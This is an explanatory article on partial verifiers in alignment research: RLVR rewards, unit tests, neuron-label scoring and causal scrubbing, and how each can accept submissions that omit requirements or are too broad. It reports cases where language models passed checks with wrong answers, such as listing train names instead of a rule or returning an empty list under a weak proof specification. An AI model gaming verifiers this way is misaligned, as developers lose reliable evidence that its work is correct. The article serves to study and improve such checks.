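# Partial verifiers in AI alignment: checks that confirm what is claimed but miss what is omitted or overbroad

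## What does it mean for a verifier to check sufficiency but not necessity?

In machine learning, a verifier is a program, trained model or person that judges a piece of work and returns either a pass or fail or a score. AI developers rely on verifiers because judging work often takes less effort than producing it, and because models produce far more work than people can read. Many verifiers try a submission, which is whatever the model or researcher hands in, on some cases and pass it if it is enough to give the right result on those cases. Such a check can miss that the submission leaves out something the task needs, or that it contains or claims more than it should. A verifier that can miss these problems is a partial verifier.

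The pattern appears in four areas of alignment research. In interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, researchers give a neuron or feature a short label ("fires on dogs") or identify a circuit, a small set of a network's parts that they think produces some behaviour. They then check that the label fits the inputs where the feature is active, or that the circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself. In programming, unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Step graders, or process reward models, score each step of a written solution, so they can catch a bad step behind a correct final answer but do not score missing steps. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who typically knows less than they do and must decide based on what they raise.

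Developers also train models on a verifier's score. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced and named the best-known method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a problem and writes an answer. A checking function returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero if it is not, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that rewarded answers become more likely. The checking function replaces the reward model, a second network that reinforcement learning from human feedback uses to predict which answers people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, recommends RLVR for mathematics and code, where a machine can often check correctness, but adds that even there the rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

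A popular variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem. Each answer gets an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose a model writes eight programs and two of them pass the tests. With rewards of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, those two get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. If one of the two is correct and the other is a shortcut that happens to satisfy the tests, both still get the same advantage, because the formula uses only the rewards.

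Wrong programs often pass a verifier's tests. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) examined programs that two small Qwen models wrote before any reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Of the programs that passed the public tests of three coding benchmarks, between 20% and 67% were wrong, depending on the benchmark. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer can observe during RLVR is in general not enough to detect the errors a verifier accepts.

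### Two readings of "necessary"

Calling the verifier a test of sufficiency but not necessity is ambiguous, because "necessary" has two meanings here, and each corresponds to a different fault.

*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a server that any of three things will crash: a power failure, the loss of both its disks (which hold identical copies of the data), or the loss of one disk together with the CPU. If an engineer proposes a power failure together with a failure of disk 1, a verifier that checks only whether a set of faults would cause an outage will accept the proposal. But the disk failure is surplus, because the power failure is enough by itself. The proposal therefore fails on one reading of "necessary", which requires every part of a submission to be needed.

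The engineer then drops the disk and proposes the power failure alone. The verifier accepts again, and now there is nothing left to remove. But the server can also go down with its power supply intact if both disks fail. The power failure is therefore not necessary either on the other reading, under which the result must not occur without the submission. Guarding only the power supply would not prevent every further outage.

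The surplus disk is an example of overbreadth, where a submission includes or claims more than is true or needed. The missing disk failures are an omission, where the submission leaves out something the task needs. The verifier can accept a submission with either problem. As Tsui and colleagues point out, a single call to such a verifier shows only that a set is sufficient, so a model in training earns the same reward for the power failure alone as for the power failure plus any amount of padding (surplus content that the verifier does not penalise). In their analysis, penalising size to correct this overbreadth does favour smaller sets, but training then collapses onto the smallest sufficient set, here the power failure, and the answer omits the disk failures. The argument assumes that adding a fault never brings the server back up, which is reasonable for servers but less so for neural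 networks, where one component can interfere with another.

Circuit researchers already distinguish the two faults. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how the language model GPT-2 small identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something, sets three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well alone as the whole model does. It is complete if it still matches the model when researchers disable the same parts in both, and minimal if each of its components makes a real difference under at least one such condition. The paper's toy example is a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either does. One circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only that one omits half the mechanism. Recent work, such as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), still applies these criteria. A similar worry underlies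 the objection that causal scrubbing, another way of testing explanations of a model's behaviour, guarantees only sufficiency.

Papers on mechanistic interpretability use the word "necessary" in different senses. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses it for minimality, meaning whether a circuit needs all of its components. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, apply it to the whole circuit, which researchers test by removing the circuit from the model and seeing whether the behaviour changes. By that standard, a circuit that only duplicates work done elsewhere in the model is sufficient but not necessary, even if it is minimal.

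Different fields can use "necessary" and "sufficient" in opposite ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* finds a systematic ambiguity in both concepts. A correct program passes every valid test, so passing the tests is a necessary condition of correctness. Xu and colleagues describe unit tests this way and warn against treating the condition as sufficient. But it is equally valid to describe the same tests as checking that the program is sufficient for the inputs tried.

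Labels on neurons cause similar confusion. A researcher who examines the inputs on which a neuron fires, and finds the labelled concept in every one, has tested the statement "if the neuron fires, the concept is present". That statement makes the concept a necessary condition for firing. The check doesn't test the converse, that the concept is sufficient for firing. But a reader told that the label "passed a sufficiency check" could easily think it did. The terms "omission" and "overbreadth" avoid this problem because they describe what is wrong with the submission, not the direction of an implication.

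### The two sets

A picture with two sets makes the difference easier to see. Let T be the cases where the property in question really holds, such as all the inputs on which a neuron fires. Let E be the cases that the submission covers, such as all the inputs that fit the neuron's label. An omission leaves part of T outside E, while overbreadth leaves part of E outside T. Two familiar measures follow:

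- Recall is P(E|T), the share of T that E covers. Omissions lower it.
- Precision is P(T|E), the share of E that lies in T. Overbreadth lowers it.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three, so the right label is "pet". Four candidate labels score as follows.

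| Label | Pictures covered | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| cat | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| pet | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 6 | 100% | 50% |

Suppose a researcher draws pictures only from T, the ones on which the neuron fires. Each of them shows an animal, so the label "animal" fits as well as "pet". Only a picture from outside T, such as the bear, can reveal that "animal" is too broad. A researcher who draws only from E has the reverse problem. To test the label "dog", they collect pictures of dogs and confirm that the neuron fires on all of them, but they never test the cat, so they don't discover that the label is too narrow. In either case, adding more pictures from the same set doesn't help.

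Recall and precision also apply when a submission consists of parts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations of a rule-based gatekeeper's allow-or-block decisions, where the parts are the features an explanation cites. A set of features is sufficient if no change to the remaining features could alter the decision. If three features settle a decision and an explanation cites those three plus three irrelevant ones, its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%, but a check of sufficiency alone gives it the maximum score.

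### A sorting program that passes

Even for a task as simple as sorting a list, it is easy to write a check that accepts wrong output. The course notes *Week 9* define a correct sort as one whose output is in order and contains exactly the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. If a checker tests only the order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass any number of tests, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order.

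*Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives another version, in which the program overwrites the array with the numbers from 1 to n. The result is sorted but unrelated to the input's values. In an exercise from the University of Texas at Austin's *Specifications for a Sorting Program*, the input is 7, 7, 2, 3, 6 and the output is 2, 3, 5, 6, 7. The output is missing one 7, which is an omission, and includes a 5 that wasn't in the input, which is overbreadth. With the input's elements as T and the output's as E, recall and precision are both 80%, but the output still passes a test that checks only order.

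In these examples, preserving the elements is an unchecked property, a requirement that the verifier never tests. Running the same test on more inputs cannot expose a violation. Even a mathematical proof, which covers every possible input, does not help if the proved statement is too weak. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, had language models write programs together with proofs that the programs met a formal specification. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification required the result to be in order, and required that a number x be in the result exactly when x was in the input and occurred once in the result. A model wrote a program that returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The empty list meets the second requirement because no x is in it or occurs in it once, so both sides of the "exactly when" are false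 for every x.

A single ordinary test, with a non-empty input and the expected output written next to it, would have caught this. Other specifications were also too weak. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful outputs for each combination of programming language and data source, and judged about 9% of the specifications behind them too weak and another 15% poor translations from elsewhere. The sample is small, but it shows that code can be "formally verified" with a good deal left unchecked.

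An improved sorting checker compares each output with the correct sorted list, so a program that always returns the empty list fails on the first non-empty input. But a program that sorts properly and drops repeated values will pass every test in which the input has no repeats. This failure is an unsampled case, meaning that the verifier could detect it but did not draw an input that triggers it. More samples can expose it.

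How many more depends on how often the failure occurs. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn input triggers it. One draw misses the failure with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply, so n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

If each test has a probability p = 10% of exposing the failure, the chance that three tests all miss it is 0.9³, or about 73%. If p = 0.1%, even a hundred tests miss it 90% of the time. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes roughly 3/p tests, which is 29 when p = 10% and about 3,000 when p = 0.1%. If the verifier doesn't check the property at all, it will miss the failure however many tests are run.

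The value of p depends on how the inputs are drawn as well as on the program. If each test is a list of five numbers picked at random from 1 to 10, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat, and three tests miss the faulty sort less than 3% of the time. If the numbers run from 1 to 1,000, only about 1% of the lists contain a repeat, and a hundred tests miss it 37% of the time. A tester who thinks of duplicates needs just one test. Usually nobody knows p for failures that have not yet appeared, so estimators of unseen failures are useful.

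Whether a failure counts as an unsampled case or an unchecked property can also depend on what counts as "the same test". In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them. A good answer would be that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. That answer passes an extensional check, which looks only at the outputs on the given cases, and it will pass every time the check is repeated on those trains. Helff and colleagues therefore also ran each answer on a copy of the task that renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and other attributes, so that the rule about red cars would still work but the list of names would fail.

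## Do scores for neuron and feature labels catch labels that are too broad or too narrow?

Labeling a neuron "dogs" means claiming that it fires on dogs and nothing else. Researchers cannot test a label on every possible input, so they use somewhere between a handful and a few hundred. Whether they notice that the label is too broad or too narrow depends on which inputs they pick and how they score the results.

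### Writing and scoring a label

The usual method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. They first ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation, or how strongly it fired, on each token (a word or piece of a word). For each neuron, they then gave GPT-4 the excerpts with the strongest activations, along with the activations themselves. They used 20 excerpts per neuron, according to Bau Lab's notes on the method, *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 then wrote a short label for what the excerpts had in common.

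Many researchers now label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of active parts, called features. A neuron often fires on several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature stands for only one. The labelling steps are much the same.

Another model, the scorer, then tests the label. In simulation, the test that Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer reads the label and an excerpt and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p:

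r = mean[(a − ā)(p − p̄)] / (σ_a σ_p)

Here ā and p̄ are averages over all tokens in all excerpts, and σ_a and σ_p are the standard deviations. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed two cheaper tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and decides which activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer reads excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. Researchers often report the result as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating excerpts the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating excerpts it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection with a Llama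 model costs about $590 per 100,000 features, compared with $18,700 for simulating token by token, so researchers can afford to test each label on more excerpts.

EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad for this feature, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Researchers knew from the start that labels could be too broad. Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Leo Gao with first noticing that the labels were overly broad and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron.

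In this example, the broad label is the one with words missing. Leaving a condition out of a label makes it cover more inputs, so an omission in the wording makes the label too broad. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system that helps people review labels, has separate categories for labels that miss a shared context, such as a topic or tone, and labels that miss a shared surface pattern, such as a common suffix.

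Comparing a label's detection and fuzzing scores can reveal that it omits the context in which the feature activates. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as activating on verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer recognised the marked verbs as the right kind of word, but such verbs occur in all sorts of sentences, and the label didn't specify which of those sentences activate the feature.

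### Why recall cannot tell "pet" from "animal"

Human raters often test labels too, by judging whether a label fits the inputs on which the neuron fires most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this procedure measures only recall.

In one example, a neuron fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Recall counts only the pictures the neuron fires on, so "pet" and "animal" both get 100%, as would "anything at all".

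Precision penalises "animal" but doesn't distinguish "dog" or "cat" from "pet". A score that penalises both faults has to count the pictures that fit the label but don't make the neuron fire, as well as those that make it fire but don't fit the label. Intersection over union (IoU) does this by dividing the number of pictures that both fit the label and make the neuron fire by the number that do at least one of the two. The F1 score does it by taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that is low if either of them is low.

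| Label | Fits label and neuron fires | Fits label or neuron fires | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 3 | 67% | 80% |
| cat | 1 | 3 | 33% | 50% |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 3 | 6 | 50% | 67% |

Only "pet" gets a perfect score on either IoU or F1. The two scores always rank labels the same way, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). The formulas are more dependable than the names "recall" and "precision", because some papers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names.

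### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that apply to any scoring formula. Both tests start with a neuron and its correct label, which is written as a list with a 1 for each input that shows the concept and a 0 for each of the others.

- The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half. The result imitates a label that is too narrow.
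- The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the list has about twice as many 1s as before. The result imitates a label that is too broad.

A good formula should give the damaged list a lower score than the original. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each formula to run from 0 to 1, then measured the share of neurons for which the score dropped by more than 0.001. They did this for real neurons and similar units in eight vision and language settings, and for simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. A formula passes if its score drops by that much for more than 90% of neurons in every version of both tests.

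Only five of the 18 formulas passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity (which resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Some of the results for real units were:

| Formula | Notices missing labels | Notices extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
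| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, inputs drawn uniformly | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% |

AUC (also written AUROC) and balanced accuracy are the usual formulas for detection and fuzzing, and both often miss labels that are too broad. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active input gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one.

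This happens because most neurons and features fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 texts, and a label fits those 100 plus another 100. The label's precision is 50% and its F1 is 67%. But it still correctly excludes 9,800 of the 9,900 texts where the neuron doesn't fire, so its balanced accuracy is 99.5%. If the neuron fires on only 10 texts and the label fits those plus another 10, balanced accuracy is 99.95%, and the drop is too small to count in the test.

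Someone who mislabels a neuron for dogs is more likely to write "animals" than to pick a random set of extra pictures, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories. The results were essentially the same. They present the tests as a minimum requirement. A formula that fails should not be used alone, but one that passes may have other weaknesses. Cosine similarity, for example, is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

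### Top-and-random sampling

The last two rows of the table both use correlation, but on different inputs. Correlation passes on a uniform sample but fails under top-and-random sampling, where half the inputs are those that activate the neuron most strongly and half are random. Bills and colleagues used this mixture for simulation, and other groups adopted it. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones.

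Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 texts, and its label fits those 100 and 100 others. Over all 10,000 texts, the extra 100 lower the label's correlation with the neuron from 1 to about 0.70, counting each text as simply active or inactive. But if the score uses only the 25 texts that activate the neuron most and 25 random ones, the extra texts can affect it only if they appear in the random sample. Each random text has a 1% chance of being one of them, so there is a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) that none appears and the broad label scores the same as the correct one. For a neuron that fires on 10 texts and a label that fits 20, that chance is over 97%.

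These texts are unsampled cases, in the terms used earlier. The test could detect the fault if it drew enough random texts. Raters who see only top-activating inputs never check precision, however many inputs they see. In practice, the difference is small if the test would need thousands of random texts to detect the fault but uses only 25.

Still, researchers have a good reason to include top texts, because a small uniform sample may contain no text that activates the feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens in total. A random test set will probably contain neither, so it can't show whether the label predicts when the feature fires. Importance sampling, which draws informative inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling, can reduce the conflict between including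 active texts and keeping the sample representative.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each formula picks out the right label for neurons whose function is already known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. A perfect formula would score 1, and guessing would score about 0. Correlation with uniform sampling scored highest, at 0.88. With top-and-random sampling, correlation scored 0.66, slightly below recall at 0.67.

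### The GPT-2 XL labels

OpenAI reported in 2023 that over 1,000 neurons had labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which it took to mean that, according to GPT-4, the labels accounted for most of the neurons' top-activating behaviour. That description is accurate, but it doesn't establish how well the labels fit the neurons' other behaviour.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these high-scoring labels. To find labels that were too broad, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each label, put each in a sentence and checked whether the neuron fired. To find labels that were too narrow, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

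The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. On average, then, a neuron did not fire on about a third of the text that fitted its label, and the label missed half of the text on which the neuron fired. One neuron, labelled as firing on four-digit years, fired on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another. A neuron labelled as firing on days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels were still informative, with an average F1 of 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons.

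The original scores did not predict which labels had a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 labels had scores of 0.8 or more, so the result shows only that a higher score was no reason for more confidence among the labels that GPT-4 rated most highly. The score may still separate good labels from terrible ones.

Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5 if half the test cases are mentions of 2001. The simulation score, however, used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", which the label predicts correctly. The mistake can only show up if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share q of the corpus does, the probability is

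1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", this chance is 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, a scorer that follows the label exactly gets a correlation of 1.

Huang and colleagues' own precision test avoids this problem because it draws cases from the label. Half of its cases mention 2001, and the neuron doesn't activate on any of them. They also tested whether a neuron affects what the model does, which simulation, detection and fuzzing don't measure. Using prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. They found little or no evidence that it did.

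### A rule that ignores the label

A wrong label can score as well as a right one, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) found that a high score may not require a label at all.

Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, using data from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features, labels and past fuzzing results. The activating excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the software cut them to put the strongest activation in the middle. The strongest activation falls there in 91.3% of cases, and the middle token is then nearly always marked. In the non-activating excerpts, the software places the marks with a random number generator that it resets each time, so they repeatedly land in the same positions, and hardly ever in the middle.

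A rule can exploit this by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Its balanced accuracy is 0.979 without using the label or the text, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read both. Another rule, which only counts the marks, gets 0.969, because activating excerpts have 1.9 marks on average and non-activating ones have 3.6.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts were instead spread uniformly at random, the first rule's balanced accuracy would be 0.880, and it would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, about what chance would give. The counting rule does not depend on where those marks are, so it is safer evidence.

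Chen did not find that the scorers used these shortcuts. They still accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating excerpts that had no mark in the middle, though 11 cases are too few to settle the matter. Chen also did not find that the flaw changes which features score best. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, to score 49 features by simulation, once on Neuronpedia's excerpts and once on excerpts cut at random positions. Scores averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and 0.331 on the randomly cut ones, but the two sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. With a single scorer and 49 features, the test could have missed modest changes in the ranking.

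The result undermines the use of a score's level as evidence. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 looks good compared with 0.50 for guessing, but much less so compared with 0.97 for counting marks. Chen proposes reporting the score of the best rule of this kind next to every score, and checking that the score collapses when each feature gets another feature's label. Jev passes on the randomly cut excerpts, where its score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 with shuffled labels and the best rule based on position scored 0.015.

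The top-and-random data that OpenAI released has a similar weakness. The files list each neuron's five top excerpts first. On a sample of 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations from the labels. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so the order couldn't have raised its score. But knowing only which excerpts were the top ones was enough to beat GPT-4's average, and a label that is too broad can often identify those excerpts as well as the correct label can.

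### Labels in 2026

Some tools now depend on label scores. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-written text from labelled features, so that a teacher or reviewer can see why it flagged a document. They kept only features whose labels scored above a threshold. If a label that is too broad passes, a reader will think the detector responds to more than it does.

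How broad a label is depends partly on which excerpts the labelling model sees. In one case that Paulo and colleagues describe, the top excerpts led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the feature's whole activation range led to a label that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader label had a higher detection score, 0.93 against 0.74. For another feature, the top excerpts gave a clear label about food, which scored 0.89, while excerpts from the whole range gave a vague label about prepositions, articles and quantity words, which scored 0.54. In general, labels from top excerpts were better at rejecting inactive text but worse at recognising weak activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the top excerpts would have hidden this weakness.

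Testing labels on more random inactive text is an inefficient way to find the ones that are too broad. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive passages per feature and takes the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that match the label and the share of inactive ones that don't. A label that matches everything gets 0, whereas recall alone would give it a perfect score. But if a feature is active in one passage in a thousand, a label that matches all of those passages plus 1% of the rest has a precision of only about 9%. If the four inactive passages are random, that label will still get a perfect score 96% of the time.

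A more efficient way to catch broad labels is to use hard negatives, which are inactive excerpts that resemble the active ones. EleutherAI tried finding them through neighbouring features, which have similar directions in the network's activations. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a neighbour might fire on "stop" in "bus stop", and that excerpt would immediately show that "the word stop" is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label against up to 50 random inactive excerpts and, separately, up to 50 on which a similar feature fires. It also uses one model to write the labels and another to test them. However, hard negatives can only expose confusion with the neighbours that a researcher thought to include, and they don't detect narrow labels.

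Another approach is to have a language model write new texts that fit the label and see whether the feature fires. This is good at catching labels that are too broad, because the feature won't respond to many of the texts. EleutherAI found that the texts written from a significant fraction of its labels did not activate the feature, and suggested missing context as one possible reason.

Scores based on generated inputs have the opposite bias, towards narrow labels. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", but its label is "stop after don't". A model given that label will write sentences containing "don't stop", and the feature will fire on all of them, so the test will miss the "won't" cases. Oikarinen and colleagues also trace the bias to the comparison group. Researchers usually compare the generated inputs with an existing dataset and treat everything in the dataset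 as lacking the concept, although some of it may have the concept too. They then choose formulas that tolerate this mistake, and those formulas fail the missing-labels test.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used generated texts to train a model that writes labels. A label's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces, so one strongly activating text is enough for a high score. One of the resulting labels mentions the Dart programming language, a particular library, a particular file and three programming terms. A text written from it activated the feature strongly, while a text written from Neuronpedia's label, which was about web development and programming instructions, did not activate it at all. So Neuronpedia's label was too broad or wrong. But the strong activation does not show whether the feature also fires on Dart code without those terms, or on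 something else.

The two methods have opposite biases, so researchers can combine them. Huang and colleagues (2023) measured precision on generated sentences and recall on existing text, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the same combination.

Even a score that penalises both faults may depend heavily on how researchers ran the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored features of two language models repeatedly while changing the text corpus, the random draw of excerpts, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the labels. Together these choices caused more variation in the scores than the type of sparse autoencoder, although comparing types is one of the main uses of the scores. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

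Detection was the most stable test, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even when only the wording of the label changed. Paulo and colleagues, however, had earlier found that fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than simulation or detection did. Some of the differences between corpora may be real, since a feature for computer code will naturally behave differently on Wikipedia. That can't explain differences between sets of excerpts drawn from the same corpus. Average scores barely changed between these draws, but for simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as two random selections would.

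## Does an explanation that reproduces a model's behaviour say what the model does?

A label only predicts when a neuron or feature fires. Researchers test more ambitious explanations by substituting them for what they explain and checking whether they reproduce the same result. If a circuit explains how a model completes a sentence, it should still complete the sentence when researchers disable the rest of the model. If a paragraph explains an activation, a second model should be able to rebuild the activation from the paragraph. An explanation can do well on either test and still be incomplete or partly false.

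### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing to test hypotheses about how a network's parts produce a behaviour. Researchers write the hypothesis as a small diagram of the computation and match each step to a part of the network. The diagram implies that certain activations are interchangeable. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part only determines whether a number x in the input is greater than 3. Researchers can then replace that part's activation on an input where x is 5 with its activation on an input where x is 8, and the network should perform as well as before. If a part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, they can replace its activation with one from any input.

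Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows and then measures the network's loss, or average error. Redwood reports the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

Here L_original is the loss of the untouched network, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss when researchers shuffle the correct answers among the inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the swaps don't raise the loss on average, and the result is about 100%.

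In its *Causal scrubbing* appendix, Redwood explains why the method swaps activations instead of setting them to zero. A network might normally use modules M1 and M2, but have learned to use M3 whenever M2 is silent. Setting M2 to zero would then bring in M3, and the network would perform almost as well as before, making M2 look irrelevant. If M2 instead gets its activation from another input, it is still active but carries the wrong information, so M3 stays unused and performance drops.

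*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose workings were already known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and each of 24 hypotheses proposed a different order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers, and the loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. Swapping the two digits that the program added first did not change the loss, because their sum is the same either way.

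But a hypothesis can also pass by ruling nothing out. For any network and any behaviour, the hypothesis that every detail of the network matters allows no swaps, so the scrubbed network is identical to the original and recovers 100% of the loss. Critics therefore object that causal scrubbing guarantees only that an explanation is sufficient, and that "the whole model matters" would pass as an explanation of everything.

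Redwood replied that it was experimenting with explanations learned by gradient descent under two further requirements. The first is a penalty on size, measured as the number of dimensions of the network's internal state that are in use according to the explanation. The second is robustness to an adversary that tries to change the scrubbed network's predictions by adding back parts that are unimportant according to the explanation. The size penalty discourages overbreadth but, as in the server example, can favour a small set that leaves something out. The robustness requirement is meant to catch such omissions. Redwood did not expect the two requirements to answer every concern.

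Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between hypotheses that give the same outputs. If a researcher proposes that part of a network sorts a list, the hypothesis passes whether that part uses the Quicksort or Mergesort algorithm. Redwood acknowledges that a lookup table of a component's outputs would pass too, and that the method checks interpretations without ensuring that they are informative. This is a practical risk because two implementations can agree on every test input but behave very differently on others.

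### Errors that cancel in the average

*Practical Pitfalls* also found that causal scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that wrongly predicts the model's outputs. In its simplest example, the input is two bits and the correct answer is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. The model instead always returns the first bit, and the hypothesis is that it returns the second.

If only the second bit mattered, any two inputs with the same second bit would be interchangeable. For the input 01, causal scrubbing therefore runs the model on either 01 or 11, with equal probability. The model still returns the first bit, so it answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The correct answer is 1, so the average error is 0.5. The same happens for every input:

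| Input | Correct answer | Model's answer | Error before scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The swaps make the model worse on 00 and 10, which it had got right, and better on 01 and 11, which it had got wrong. These changes cancel out, so the average doesn't show that the hypothesis is false.

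This model does no better than shuffled answers, which also have a loss of 0.5, so the percentage of loss recovered is strictly 0/0. A second example avoids that problem. Here the model adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the false hypothesis is that the model ignores it. Scrubbing replaces the last number at random:

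- Half the time the replacement equals the original, and the error stays at 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which lowers the answer by 2 and happens to make it correct.
- A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The average error is still 2. Shuffled answers have a loss of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%, of the loss.

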